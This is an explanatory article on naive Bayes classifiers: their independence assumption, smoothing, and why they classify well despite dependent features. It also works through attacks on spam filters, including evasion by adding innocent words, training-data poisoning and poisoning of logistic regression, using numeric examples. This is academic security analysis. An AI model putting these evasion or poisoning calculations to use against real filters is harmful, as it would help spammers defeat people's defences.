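# Naive Bayes classifiers and the analysis of adversarial attacks

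## What is a naive Bayes classifier, and what does it assume?

A naive Bayes classifier is a statistical method for sorting inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. It uses features, which are measured properties of an input, such as whether an email contains the word "free". From past examples, it estimates how common each feature value is in each class. It then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence given a class into the probability of the class given the evidence. The method is called "naive" because it makes the simplifying assumption that, among inputs of the same class, the value of one feature gives no information about the value of any other.

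*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the text version of naive Bayes to M. E. Maron, who proposed it at the RAND Corporation in 1961 for assigning subject categories to journal abstracts. Naive Bayes spam filtering began in 1998 and within a few years was the most popular kind, according to *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek). Programs such as SpamAssassin and Bogofilter used it.

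Spammers reacted by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this contest as a mathematical game, with naive Bayes as the classifier under attack. Researchers have often returned to naive Bayes since, largely because its score is a sum, which makes an attacker's options easy to compute.

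### From Bayes' rule to a product

Write $y$ for the class and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the features of one input. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid y)}{P(x_1, \dots, x_n)}$$

The prior $P(y)$ is the share of all inputs that belong to class $y$. The second factor in the numerator, the likelihood, is the probability that an input of class $y$ has exactly this combination of features. The denominator is the same for every class, so we can ignore it when comparing classes.

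Nothing so far is naive. The trouble is the likelihood, because it asks for the probability of a whole combination. With two features, the rules of probability always allow the split

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = P(x_1 \mid x_2, y)\,P(x_2 \mid y)$$

The naive assumption is that $x_2$ makes no difference to $x_1$ once $y$ is fixed, so that $P(x_1 \mid x_2, y)$ is just $P(x_1 \mid y)$. Applying the same step to all $n$ features turns the likelihood into a product:

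$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(y) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid y)$$

The independence assumption greatly reduces the number of probabilities a model has to learn. Suppose there are two classes and $n$ yes-or-no features. *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers* (Mitchell, 2017) shows that a model without the assumption needs $2(2^n - 1)$ probabilities, one for each of the $2^n$ feature combinations in each class, less one per class because the probabilities must sum to one. With the assumption, the model needs only one per feature and class, or $2n$. Either model also needs one more for the prior. Leaving that out, four features require 30 probabilities without the assumption and 8 with it, while thirty features require about 2.1 billion and 60. Mitchell's draft gives "more than 3 billion" for thirty features, but his own formula gives the smaller figure. Each probability needs several examples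 to estimate, and nobody has enough labelled email to estimate billions of them.

### Conditional independence is not plain independence

The derivation uses conditional independence. Features $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given a class $C$ if $P(A \mid B, C) = P(A \mid C)$ for all their values.

In Mitchell's example, rain and thunder tend to occur together, so someone who hears that it is raining should think thunder more likely. But lightning causes thunder, so someone who already knows whether there was lightning learns nothing more about thunder from the rain. Rain and thunder are dependent in general but, in this simple picture of storms, independent given lightning.

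Independent events can also become dependent once something else is known. Two fair dice are independent, but once you learn that their sum is even, a 3 on the first die means that the second must be odd. So neither kind of independence implies the other, and a naive Bayes spam filter allows "free" and "winner" to be correlated across a mailbox as a whole. It assumes only that within spam, and within legitimate mail, the presence of one word doesn't make the other more or less likely.

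Features are usually dependent even within a class. A spam message that contains "million" is surely more likely than other spam to contain "dollars". The phrase "naive Bayes assumption" tends to blur a choice about the classifier with a property of the data. The classifier's formula multiplies the features' probabilities whether or not the features are independent in the data. It often classifies well when they are dependent, because the correct class only has to score highest and the probabilities don't have to be right. But a theorem about the formula is different from a theorem about data with independent features, even when both mention naive Bayes.

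### The score and the threshold

Products of many small probabilities are awkward, and a computer will eventually round them to zero. Practitioners therefore take logarithms. With two classes, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, dividing one class's product by the other's and taking the (natural) logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{P(y{=}1 \mid x)}{P(y{=}0 \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(y{=}1)}{P(y{=}0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid y{=}1)}{P(x_i \mid y{=}0)}$$

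The left side is the log-odds of spam, which is positive when spam is the more likely class and zero when both classes are equally likely. On the right, the first term is the prior log-odds, and each term of the sum is one feature's weight, the amount its value adds to the log-odds. The weight is positive if that value is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It does not depend on the values of the other features.

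The filter blocks a message when the score exceeds a threshold. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is zero. Usually they are not, and Dalvi and colleagues derive the threshold from the value of each outcome to the filter's owner:

$$\text{threshold} = \log\frac{U(\text{legitimate, delivered}) - U(\text{legitimate, blocked})}{U(\text{spam, blocked}) - U(\text{spam, delivered})}$$

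Suppose each correct decision scores 1, each delivered spam scores −1, and each blocked legitimate message scores −10. The threshold is then $\log(11/2)$, about 1.70, so the filter blocks a message only if the odds that it is spam are at least 5.5 to 1. Lowd and Meek instead chose the threshold that wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which made it possible to compare filters by how much spam they missed.

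Dalvi and colleagues use the term "gap" for how far a message's log-odds lie above the threshold. An attacker has to remove this gap.

### Training by counting

Training a naive Bayes classifier on discrete features means counting. The prior for spam is the fraction of training messages that are spam. The estimate of $P(x_i = v \mid y)$ is the fraction of class-$y$ messages in which feature $i$ has the value $v$. The independence assumption lets the trainer estimate each feature's probabilities separately instead of optimizing all the parameters together.

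Raw fractions have one bad failure. If a word never occurs in the legitimate training mail, its estimated probability there is zero, and because the classifier multiplies, a single occurrence of that word makes the whole product for "legitimate" zero, however innocent the rest of the message. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant $l$ to every count. For a feature with $J$ possible values, Mitchell gives

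$$\hat P(x_i = v \mid y) = \frac{\#\{x_i = v \text{ and class } y\} + l}{\#\{\text{class } y\} + lJ}$$

This is equivalent to training on $lJ$ extra examples, spread evenly over the values. When $l = 1$, the method is called Laplace smoothing.

The smoothing constant has a large effect on the weights of rare words. Lowd and Meek trained a filter on real Hotmail messages and plotted its weights. They found sharp spikes, made up of features that appeared a few times and in only one of the two classes. The smoothing constant determined the position of these spikes.

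### A filter with four words

Suppose a filter checks only whether each of four words occurs in a message. Its invented training set has 98 spam messages and 198 legitimate ones, chosen to make the smoothed fractions round. Each feature has two values, present and absent, so with $l = 1$ the trainer adds 1 to each count and 2 to each class total. "Free" occurs in 59 spam messages, which gives $60/100 = 0.60$, and in 39 legitimate ones, which gives $40/200 = 0.20$. The word's weight is $\log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10$ when it is present and $\log(0.40/0.80) = -0.69$ when it is absent.

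| Word | Spam containing it (of 98) | Legitimate containing it (of 198) | P(word given spam) | P(word given legitimate) | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 59 | 39 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.10 | −0.69 |
| winner | 29 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.005 | +4.09 | −0.35 |
| meeting | 4 | 79 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 | +0.46 |
| thanks | 9 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.61 | +0.59 |

The prior log-odds are $\log(98/198) = -0.70$, slightly in favour of legitimate mail.

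Now a message arrives that contains "free" and "winner" but neither "meeting" nor "thanks". Its score is

$$-0.70 + 1.10 + 4.09 + 0.46 + 0.59 = 5.54$$

The filter blocks the message because its score is 5.54, above the threshold of zero. The odds that the message is spam are about 254 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. About a fifth of the score comes from words that are not in the message.

Without smoothing, the probability of "winner" in legitimate mail would be zero and its weight would be infinite. With $l = 1$, the weight is 4.09. With $l = 0.1$, the value that worked best for Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter, the same counts would give a weight of 6.38, a large enough difference to change how many innocent words a spammer needs to add.

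The table also illustrates the difference between the two kinds of independence. If its numbers are right and the words are independent within each class, 33% of all mail contains "free", but 59% of the mail that contains "winner" does. The only reason for the difference is that "winner" is a strong sign of spam, and spam often contains "free".

### Three versions

The four-word filter uses the Bernoulli version of naive Bayes, which treats every word in the vocabulary as a yes-or-no feature, so absent words also affect the classification. A second version is at least as common for text. Practitioners called both "naive Bayes", and McCallum and Nigam wrote *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* partly to clear up the resulting confusion.

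The second is the multinomial version. It treats a document as a series of draws from a class's stock of words, so a word that occurs three times counts three times, and a word that does not occur contributes nothing. If $N_t$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(y{=}1)}{P(y{=}0)} + \sum_t N_t \log\frac{P(w_t \mid y{=}1)}{P(w_t \mid y{=}0)}$$

Here, $P(w_t \mid y)$ is instead the share of all word occurrences in class $y$ that are word $t$. With Laplace smoothing, the estimate is one plus the word's occurrences in the class, divided by the sum of the vocabulary size and all word occurrences in the class. The independence assumption now applies to positions in the text. The word counts are not quite independent, because in a document of fixed length, more occurrences of one word leave less room for the others.

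McCallum and Nigam use Reuters news stories to show why counting repetitions can help. Every story carries a date and therefore a number, so the presence of a number doesn't help sort the stories, but stories about company earnings contain many numbers. Across five collections of text, the multinomial version made 27% fewer errors on average than the Bernoulli version, although the Bernoulli version was slightly more accurate on a set of university web pages (87% to 86%). A spammer who repeats "thanks" ten times lowers a multinomial score ten times, while a Bernoulli filter counts only the first use.

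The Gaussian version is the usual choice for measurements such as length or temperature. It assumes that within class $y$, feature $i$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_{iy}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{iy}$. Training consists of computing these means and standard deviations.

In all three versions the score is a sum with one term per feature. Many results about attacks also require the score to be linear in the input, meaning that it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each feature. The multinomial score is linear in the word counts, as the formula shows. The Bernoulli score is linear in the 0-or-1 features. For example, switching "meeting" from absent to present always changes the score by $-2.08 - 0.46 = -2.54$. A discrete feature with three or more values, such as colour, needs a separate 0-or-1 variable for each value to make the score linear.

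The Gaussian case depends on the variances. Writing out the logarithm of the ratio of two bell curves gives, for one feature,

$$\log\frac{\sigma_{i0}}{\sigma_{i1}} + \frac{(x_i - \mu_{i0})^2}{2\sigma_{i0}^2} - \frac{(x_i - \mu_{i1})^2}{2\sigma_{i1}^2}$$

If the feature has the same standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in both classes, the $x_i^2$ terms cancel and its contribution to the score is a straight line with slope $(\mu_{i1} - \mu_{i0})/\sigma_i^2$. If the deviations differ, the score is still additive across features but quadratic in each of them. For example, suppose a feature has mean zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 2 in class 1 and 1 in class 0. Its contribution is $-0.69 + 0.375x^2$, so values between about −1.36 and 1.36 count towards class 0 and values outside that range count towards class 1. Pushing the feature steadily in one direction can therefore first help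 an attacker and then hurt, which cannot happen with a linear score.

Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek tested under the name "maximum entropy", also adds up weights to get a linear score and compares it with a threshold. In training, it fits all the weights jointly to predict the labels, whereas naive Bayes calculates each weight from its own counts.

### What an attacker can do, know and spend

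The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on such systems first by when they happen. Evasion happens after training, when the classifier is fixed and the attacker changes the input. Adding "meeting" to the message above would lower its score from 5.54 to 3.00, which is not enough to change its classification. If further small edits got the message through while it remained the same advertisement, it would be an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that the classifier gets wrong even though its true class hasn't changed.

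Poisoning happens during training and changes the classifier itself. Suppose a spammer gets 20 messages containing "meeting" into the four-word filter's training set, where the trainer correctly labels them as spam. The estimate of $P(\text{meeting} \mid \text{spam})$ rises from 0.05 to $25/120$, about 0.21, and the word's weight goes from −2.08 to −0.65. The filter is now more likely to mistake ordinary mail about meetings for spam. NIST describes a 2008 attack of this kind, in which Nelson and colleagues filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate email until a Bayes-based filter blocked so much good mail that it was hardly usable.

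Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the model and its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and see the verdicts, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Dalvi and colleagues assumed a white-box spammer who knows every probability in the filter, though they granted that this was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who have to learn about the classifier. In their spam experiments, they distinguished between passive attackers, who guess at good words using public sources such as news articles, and active attackers, who send test messages to the filter and watch what it blocks.

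Finally, changing a message has a cost for the attacker. A spammer who deletes the product's name may get past the filter but won't sell anything. Dalvi and colleagues assign a cost $W_i(x_i, x_i')$ to changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, and their attacker changes the message only when the total cost is less than the gain from getting past the filter. Lowd and Meek use a linear cost, $\sum_i a_i |x_i - x_i^a|$, where $x^a$ is the message the attacker would ideally send and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. With yes-or-no features and every $a_i$ equal to 1, this is the number of words changed. Both formulas assume that the cost of one change doesn't depend on the others. This assumption is about the attacker and is separate from how the classifier treats its features. It can fail. For example, deleting "free" costs little while the message still contains "no charge",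 but more once that phrase has also been deleted.

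## Why does it classify well when its features are not independent?

Features in real data are rarely independent within a class, but naive Bayes often classifies well anyway. In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, Domingos and Pazzani (1997) compared it on 28 data sets with three leading methods of the time: C4.5, which learns decision trees; CN2, which learns rules; and PEBLS, which classifies an input by its resemblance to stored examples. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1% against 77.6% for the runner-up, and it beat C4.5 on 19 of the 28 data sets.

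Domingos and Pazzani ruled out the possibility that naive Bayes did well on these data sets simply because their features were nearly independent. They measured the dependence between every pair of features within the classes. The average dependence explained only 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's lead over C4.5, and under 1% of the variation in its lead over the other two methods. On the Labor data set, every feature depended noticeably on at least one other, and naive Bayes still beat C4.5 by 91% to 78%. On chess endgames, where the average dependence was about a thirtieth as large, it lost by 88% to 99%. The pairwise measurements miss dependences that involve three or more features at once, which may matter in chess.

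### The right sign is enough

A score with a threshold of zero picks the likelier class whenever it has the same sign as the true log-odds. Its size also has to be right if it is used to calculate a probability. In Domingos and Pazzani's example, an input belongs to the positive class with probability 0.51, but naive Bayes estimates 0.99. Its log-odds are 4.60 instead of 0.04, more than a hundred times too large, yet it still picks the likelier class, which is the best any classifier can do on that input.

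The "zero-one loss" in their title is one for each wrong classification and zero for each right one, however confident the classifier was. They proved that with two classes, naive Bayes is optimal for an input under this loss exactly when its score and the true log-odds don't have opposite signs. This condition nearly restates what it means to classify correctly. They also calculated that it holds in half the volume of the space of possible values, where each point gives the true probability and the two products that naive Bayes compares. The probabilities themselves are right only along a line in that space. Half is a weak result, since a coin toss also picks the likelier class half the time. The calculation shows that naive Bayes can classify correctly even when its probabilities are wrong, but gives no reason to expect that on real data.

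Domingos and Pazzani proved that naive Bayes classifies every input correctly when the true rule is "all of these features" or "any of these features" and all combinations of features are equally likely. Suppose, for example, that a message is spam exactly when it contains both of two words, and all four combinations of present and absent are equally common. Then a quarter of messages are spam, and each word occurs in all of the spam and a third of the legitimate mail. The words are strongly dependent within legitimate mail, because a legitimate message with one of them never has the other. For a message with both, naive Bayes compares $\tfrac14 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.25$ for spam with $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.083$ for legitimate. It correctly chooses spam, though it gives a probability of 0.75 when the true probability is 1. If either word is missing, the product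 for spam is zero (without smoothing), so it correctly chooses legitimate. Domingos and Pazzani argued that only rather artificial departures from equally likely combinations cause problems.

Naive Bayes gets some other rules wrong. If an input is positive whenever at least 8 of 25 features are present, naive Bayes also accepts inputs with 6 or 7. A linear score can represent this rule perfectly, but training by counting puts the cutoff in the wrong place. Adding a constant to the score corrected the errors on every rule of this kind that Domingos and Pazzani tried, with up to 17 features. No constant helps with "exactly one of these two features", because no linear score can represent that rule. Naive Bayes got 46% of the test cases right on that rule, about the same as guessing.

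The argument about signs also depends on the threshold being zero. Suppose a filter should block a message only at odds of 5.5 to 1 or more, as in the earlier example. A message with a true spam probability of 0.51 should get through, but a filter that estimates the probability at 0.99 will block it. When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the filter needs roughly accurate probabilities, or its owner has to find a threshold by trial, as Lowd and Meek did. That method uses only the order of the scores, and naive Bayes seems to be better at ranking inputs than at estimating their probabilities. Zhang and Su, in *Naive Bayesian Classifiers for Ranking*, describe its probability estimates as poor but found that it ranked inputs better than C4.4, a leading decision-tree method.

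### Counting one clue three times

Log-odds can become too large when several features repeat the same evidence. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and one clue favours spam by odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If three features always appear together and each carries that same clue, naive Bayes multiplies $4 \times 4 \times 4$ and gets odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. The log-odds rise from 1.39 to 4.16, but without other evidence the message is classified as spam either way.

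If the message also has a separate clue that favours legitimate mail by 10 to 1, the correct odds of spam are 4 to 10, a probability of 0.29. Naive Bayes computes odds of 64 to 10, a probability of 0.86, and blocks the message. Contrary evidence stronger than 4 to 1 should outweigh the first clue, but with this filter it must be stronger than 64 to 1. The filter misclassifies the message when the contrary evidence falls between those two figures.

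Domingos and Pazzani worked out the case of one feature $A$ with a single exact copy, plus an independent feature $C$. Let $p$ be the probability of the positive class given $A$ alone and $q$ the probability given $C$ alone, with the classes equally common. The correct rule and the naive Bayes rule for answering "positive" are

$$q > 1 - p \qquad \text{and} \qquad q > \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

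The two boundaries lie close together. Integrating the difference between them shows that the rules give different classifications in just under 10% of the square of possible values of $p$ and $q$. When $A$ is counted three times, the figure is 14%. As the number of copies grows, it approaches 25%, the limit at which $C$ has no effect on the classification.

More training data doesn't fix this. Langley and Sage (1994), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, describe a rule on three features that naive Bayes learns easily. With one redundant feature added, it keeps misclassifying one of the eight possible inputs no matter how many examples it gets. They proposed leaving out redundant features. According to Domingos and Pazzani, this improved accuracy on some data sets and did little or nothing on others.

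Double counting matters for security because a single edit can trigger several features. Suppose a filter uses three signs of a reply: "Re:" in the subject, a line ending in "wrote:", and quoted text. Suppose they always occur together, in 40% of legitimate messages and 10% of spam. Switching any one of them from absent to present lowers the spam score by 1.79. A spammer who pastes in a fake reply switches all three and lowers the score by 5.38, which is enough to get a message with a gap of 5 through the filter. A model that accounted for the dependence would lower the score by only 1.79. The linear cost described earlier would also count this single edit as three changes.

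Signs of spam that tend to occur together can also make evasion harder. They inflate the gap between the spam and non-spam scores, so a spammer who has to disguise each sign separately has more work to do. If one edit removes them all, the inflated gap gives no protection. This is a deduction from the formula, and the size of the effect in a real filter depends on how many of its features respond to the same edit.

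### Dependences that cancel

If dependence can distort the score this much, why doesn't it flip the verdict more often? Harry Zhang pressed this objection against Domingos and Pazzani's account, as Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares (2017), in *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?*, relate. Zhang's own answer, from 2004, was that what matters is how the dependence is distributed between the classes. With two features, the rules of probability give

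$$\text{true log-odds} = \text{naive score} + \log\frac{P(x_2 \mid x_1, y{=}1)}{P(x_2 \mid y{=}1)} - \log\frac{P(x_2 \mid x_1, y{=}0)}{P(x_2 \mid y{=}0)}$$

The first logarithm measures how much knowing $x_1$ raises or lowers the probability of $x_2$ in class 1, and the second does the same for class 0. With more features, each one that depends on others adds a similar pair of terms. The naive classification is right unless the total correction changes the score's sign. Asafu-Adjei and Betensky, describing Zhang's result in *A Pairwise Naïve Bayes Approach to Bayesian Classification*, write that a dependence has no effect on classification when it is equally strong in both classes, however strong that is. The corrections for different features can also offset one another.

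Suppose "dollars" occurs in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and that both figures double, to 40% and 10%, among messages containing "million". In a message with both words, "dollars" should then add $\log 4$ to the score. Naive Bayes adds the same amount, so its score is exactly right. If the figure doubled only in spam, the word should add $\log 8$, and naive Bayes would add too little. If it doubled only in legitimate mail, the word should add $\log 2$, and naive Bayes would add too much.

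Even in the favourable case, the cancellation is exact for only some messages. When "million" appears without "dollars", the correction is $\log(0.60/0.80) - \log(0.90/0.95) = -0.23$. An error that small changes the classification only for messages close to the threshold.

Kuncheva (2006) proved in *On the optimality of Naïve Bayes with dependent binary features* that naive Bayes is optimal for two dependent yes-or-no features if the two classes are equally common and the features have the same covariance in both. The covariance is the probability that both features are present minus the product of their separate probabilities. In each class, the true probability of a combination of features equals the naive product plus or minus the covariance, so ignoring the covariance changes both classes' probabilities by the same amount and leaves the comparison between them unchanged. Kuncheva's problem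 came from veterinary medicine, where experts could estimate how often each sign of BSE occurs in sick and healthy cattle but had no data on which signs occur together.

The proof fails when one class is more common than the other, because the added amounts then differ. With three features, Kuncheva found a counterexample even for equally common classes. Equal covariances still helped in her simulations. In 10,000 random problems with three features, the error rate of naive Bayes was on average 1.6 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier when the covariances were equal, and 5.6 points above it when they were unrestricted.

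Stephens and colleagues showed, in problems with up to eight features, how the errors from assuming independence can cancel between groups of features as well as between classes. But whether the errors cancel depends on the data, so good accuracy on ordinary mail shows at most that they cancel for ordinary mail. An attacker can write messages with combinations of words for which they don't cancel.

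### Fewer examples, higher limit

The independence assumption can help when training data are scarce, even if it is false. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes with logistic regression. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the linear score with the fewest errors, so naive Bayes can at best equal it. But naive Bayes may get close to its own limiting error rate with far fewer examples. With $n$ features, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$, while naive Bayes can need only a number proportional to $\log n$. At those rates, going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the examples needed by a thousand for logistic regression and by two for naive Bayes.

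The difference comes from training by counting. Ng and Jordan showed that about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ examples, up to a constant, bring all the estimated probabilities within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The small errors that remain can still change a verdict, because the score adds up $n$ terms and their errors can accumulate. The verdicts are stable only if most inputs also have scores far from zero. Ng and Jordan proved that this happens when a fixed share of the features carry information about the class and the features are independent within each class, or dependent only weakly enough for their fluctuations to average out. For yes-or-no features, they also assumed that none is extremely rare or common in either class. Many words in email are extremely rare, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a spam filter with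 a large vocabulary.

They then ran both methods on 15 data sets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The predicted pattern mostly appeared, with naive Bayes ahead at first and logistic regression catching up or overtaking it as the training set grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on small data sets that may not have had enough examples for it to do so. In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington ran their own experiments and simulations and doubted that this pattern is so reliable.

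Domingos and Pazzani had seen a similar effect when comparing naive Bayes with the decision-tree learner C4.5. On artificial problems defined by sets of rules, naive Bayes would have misclassified 30–35% of examples even with unlimited training data, while C4.5 would have made no errors. But naive Bayes was more accurate with up to about 1,000 training examples, because C4.5's more flexible trees varied so much from one training sample to another.

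### Versions that allow some dependence

Tree-augmented naive Bayes lets each feature depend on the class and at most one other feature. Training measures how much information each pair of features shares within the classes, then links the features into a tree along the strongest connections. With thirty yes-or-no features and two classes, the model needs 118 probabilities besides the prior, about twice as many as naive Bayes. In tests that Domingos and Pazzani review, unrestricted networks of dependences tended not to improve on naive Bayes and sometimes did much worse, while the version with one extra link per feature did best overall.

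Averaged one-dependence estimators avoid choosing a tree. They build one model for each feature, in which all the other features depend on that feature and the class, and average the results. Asafu-Adjei and Betensky describe the method as leaving out models whose shared feature value is too rare in the training data, using a cutoff of 30 occurrences.

Both methods need counts for pairs of features, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. Each pair of values is also rarer than either value alone, so the estimates are less reliable for the same amount of data. In the averaging method, the computation needed to classify an example also grows with the square of the number of features. Measurements such as length have to be sorted into bins first, which loses some information.

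Correcting the strongest dependence between features doesn't always help either. Domingos and Pazzani built an artificial problem with six features on which naive Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Merging the two most dependent features into one lowered accuracy to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent raised it to 96.9%. The dependence between the first pair did little harm, and naive Bayes made errors mainly because a linear score couldn't represent the rule.

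The relaxed versions also don't score a message by simply adding up a fixed weight for each word. In a tree-augmented model, the weight of one word can depend on whether another is present, so a spammer who adds "meeting" may also change the weight of a word already in the message.

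## Why does independence make attacks easier to analyse?

A naive Bayes filter's score is a sum with one term for each feature, so the effect of one edit doesn't depend on the others. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are about a billion different messages, but an analyst can find the fewest edits that get a message past the filter using only thirty numbers, one for the effect of each edit.

Naive Bayes also trains by counting, so a researcher can work out what a poisoned example does without retraining. If the researcher builds data whose features really are independent within each class, the best possible classifier is known from the construction, and the researcher can measure a learned classifier's errors against it. This last advantage comes from the data, whereas the additive score and training by counting are properties of the classifier.

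### Adding up the edits

In a filter that checks only for "free" and "meeting", with the same weights as in the four-word example, adding "meeting" lowers the score by 2.54 and removing "free" lowers it by 1.79, whether or not the other edit is made. Making both edits therefore lowers the score by 4.33, which an analyst can work out without testing the combination.

In general, let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which switching feature $i$ lowers the score. A set $S$ of edits lowers it by

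$$\sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i$$

so the most that $k$ edits can achieve is the sum of the $k$ largest values. If that sum is smaller than the gap, no choice of $k$ edits will work. This makes the verdict a certified prediction, one proved to stay the same under every change of a stated kind and size.

The message with "free" and "winner" had a gap of 5.54. The most effective single edit, removing "winner", lowers the score by 4.44, so the verdict is certified against any one edit. Removing "winner" and adding "meeting" lowers the score by 6.98, which is enough to change the verdict. A spammer who can only add words cannot change it, because adding both "meeting" and "thanks" lowers the score by only 4.74.

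This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks. Many of them use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Suppose a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ from two yes-or-no features. Switching on $x_1$ raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is on and has no effect if $x_2$ is off. In a network with many layers of these units, the effect of one edit can depend on every other feature of the input.

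### Working out what an added example does

Now suppose a spammer gets $k$ messages that contain "meeting" but not "free" into the two-word filter's training set, correctly labelled as spam. The estimates for spam become

$$\hat P(\text{meeting} \mid \text{spam}) = \frac{5 + k}{100 + k} \qquad \hat P(\text{free} \mid \text{spam}) = \frac{60}{100 + k}$$

and those for legitimate mail stay the same. The spammer can solve for the number of messages needed. "Meeting" stops counting as a sign of legitimate mail when its probability in spam reaches 0.40, which takes 59 messages. By then the weight of "free" has fallen from 1.10 to 0.63 and the prior log-odds have risen from −0.70 to −0.23. The Gaussian version has equally simple updates. For example, adding a measurement $x$ to $n$ others with mean $\mu$ moves the mean by $(x - \mu)/(n+1)$.

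An added message affects all the estimates for its class, because they share a total. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who instead alters individual entries in the existing training data and leaves the labels alone. The class totals then stay fixed, and each alteration raises or lowers a count by one. An algorithm can therefore find the smallest number of alterations that changes the prediction for one chosen input, in time proportional to at most $nmd$ for $n$ training examples, $m$ classes and $d$ features.

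### Knowing the right answer

Suppose a researcher generates messages with two features, and half the messages are spam. Feature $A$ is present in 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. Feature $B$ is a fair coin toss, unrelated to the class. Because the researcher draws the two features independently within each class, the naive Bayes formula with the true probabilities is exactly right. The correct weight of $A$ is 1.39 when it is present and −1.39 when it is absent, and that of $B$ is always zero. This classifier is wrong on 20% of messages, which is the lowest error rate possible.

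A classifier trained on a small sample will differ from one that uses the true probabilities. Suppose $B$ is equally common in spam and legitimate email, but in a training sample of five messages per class it occurs in four spam messages and one legitimate one. With Laplace smoothing, the estimated probabilities of $B$ are 5/7 for spam and 2/7 for legitimate email, so $B$ adds 0.92 to the spam score when present and subtracts 0.92 when absent. An attacker who switches $B$ off lowers the score by 1.83. The correct change is zero, so a researcher who knows the true probabilities can tell that the whole effect is a training error. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real email, so it is much harder to tell whether a suspicious weight reflects a real pattern or an accident of the sample.

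This benefit comes from knowing how the data were generated and doesn't require independence. Kuncheva's simulations, for instance, compared naive Bayes with the best possible classifier on dependent features. But with independent features, the researcher has far fewer probabilities to specify and can compare the learned score with the correct one weight by weight.

### Which other models have these properties?

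| Model | Do the effects of edits add up? | Does an added example only change counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Yes | No, training fits all the weights together |
| Tree-augmented naive Bayes | No, one word's weight can depend on another word | Yes, as long as the tree stays the same |
| Deep network | No | No |

The table leaves out the known best classifier because it can be used as a comparison for any model. For example, a researcher can train a deep network on data with independent features and compare its classifications with the correct ones, even though the network's score isn't a sum.

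### Poisoning a model that has to be optimized

Logistic regression finds its weights by minimizing a loss, a measure of how badly its predicted probabilities fit the training labels. Write $\beta$ for the weights, $m_\beta(x_i)$ for the predicted probability of class 1 and $\lambda$ for the strength of a penalty on large weights. At the minimum,

$$\sum_i \left(m_\beta(x_i) - y_i\right) x_i + 2\lambda\beta = 0$$

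Each prediction in this equation depends on the weights of all the features present in that example. A new training example can therefore shift every weight, and in general there is no formula for the result.

An attacker who wants to choose the best poison faces a two-level optimization problem. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write it as

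$$\max_{\text{poison}} \; L(\text{clean}, \hat\beta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \left[ L(\text{clean} + \text{poison}, \beta) + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2 \right]$$

In the inner problem, the victim trains a classifier on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the features of the added examples to make that classifier as bad as possible on the clean data. Each choice of features creates a different inner problem. For logistic regression, the inner problem is easy, but the combined problem has many local optima where a search can get stuck.

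Finding a damaging attack still takes little computation. Costa and colleagues used local search on eight data sets, including a standard spam collection. Adding 5% poisoned examples to the spam data reduced accuracy on new messages by 26 percentage points, and the search took about a minute. Proving that no worse attack exists was much harder. They made 128 attempts with a general-purpose solver, each limited to an hour, and none succeeded. A defender who wants a guarantee needs an upper limit on the damage. With 5% poison, their best upper limit, measured by the loss on clean data, was 6% above the best attack found for spam and 62% above it for breast cancer diagnosis.

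This isn't directly comparable to Bian and colleagues' fast algorithm, because their attacker wants to change one prediction, while Costa and colleagues' attacker wants to do damage overall. In a deep network, the inner problem itself takes a lot of computation to solve and has many local optima. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes back-gradient descent, which approximates the answer without fully solving the inner problem.

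### A linear score is not enough

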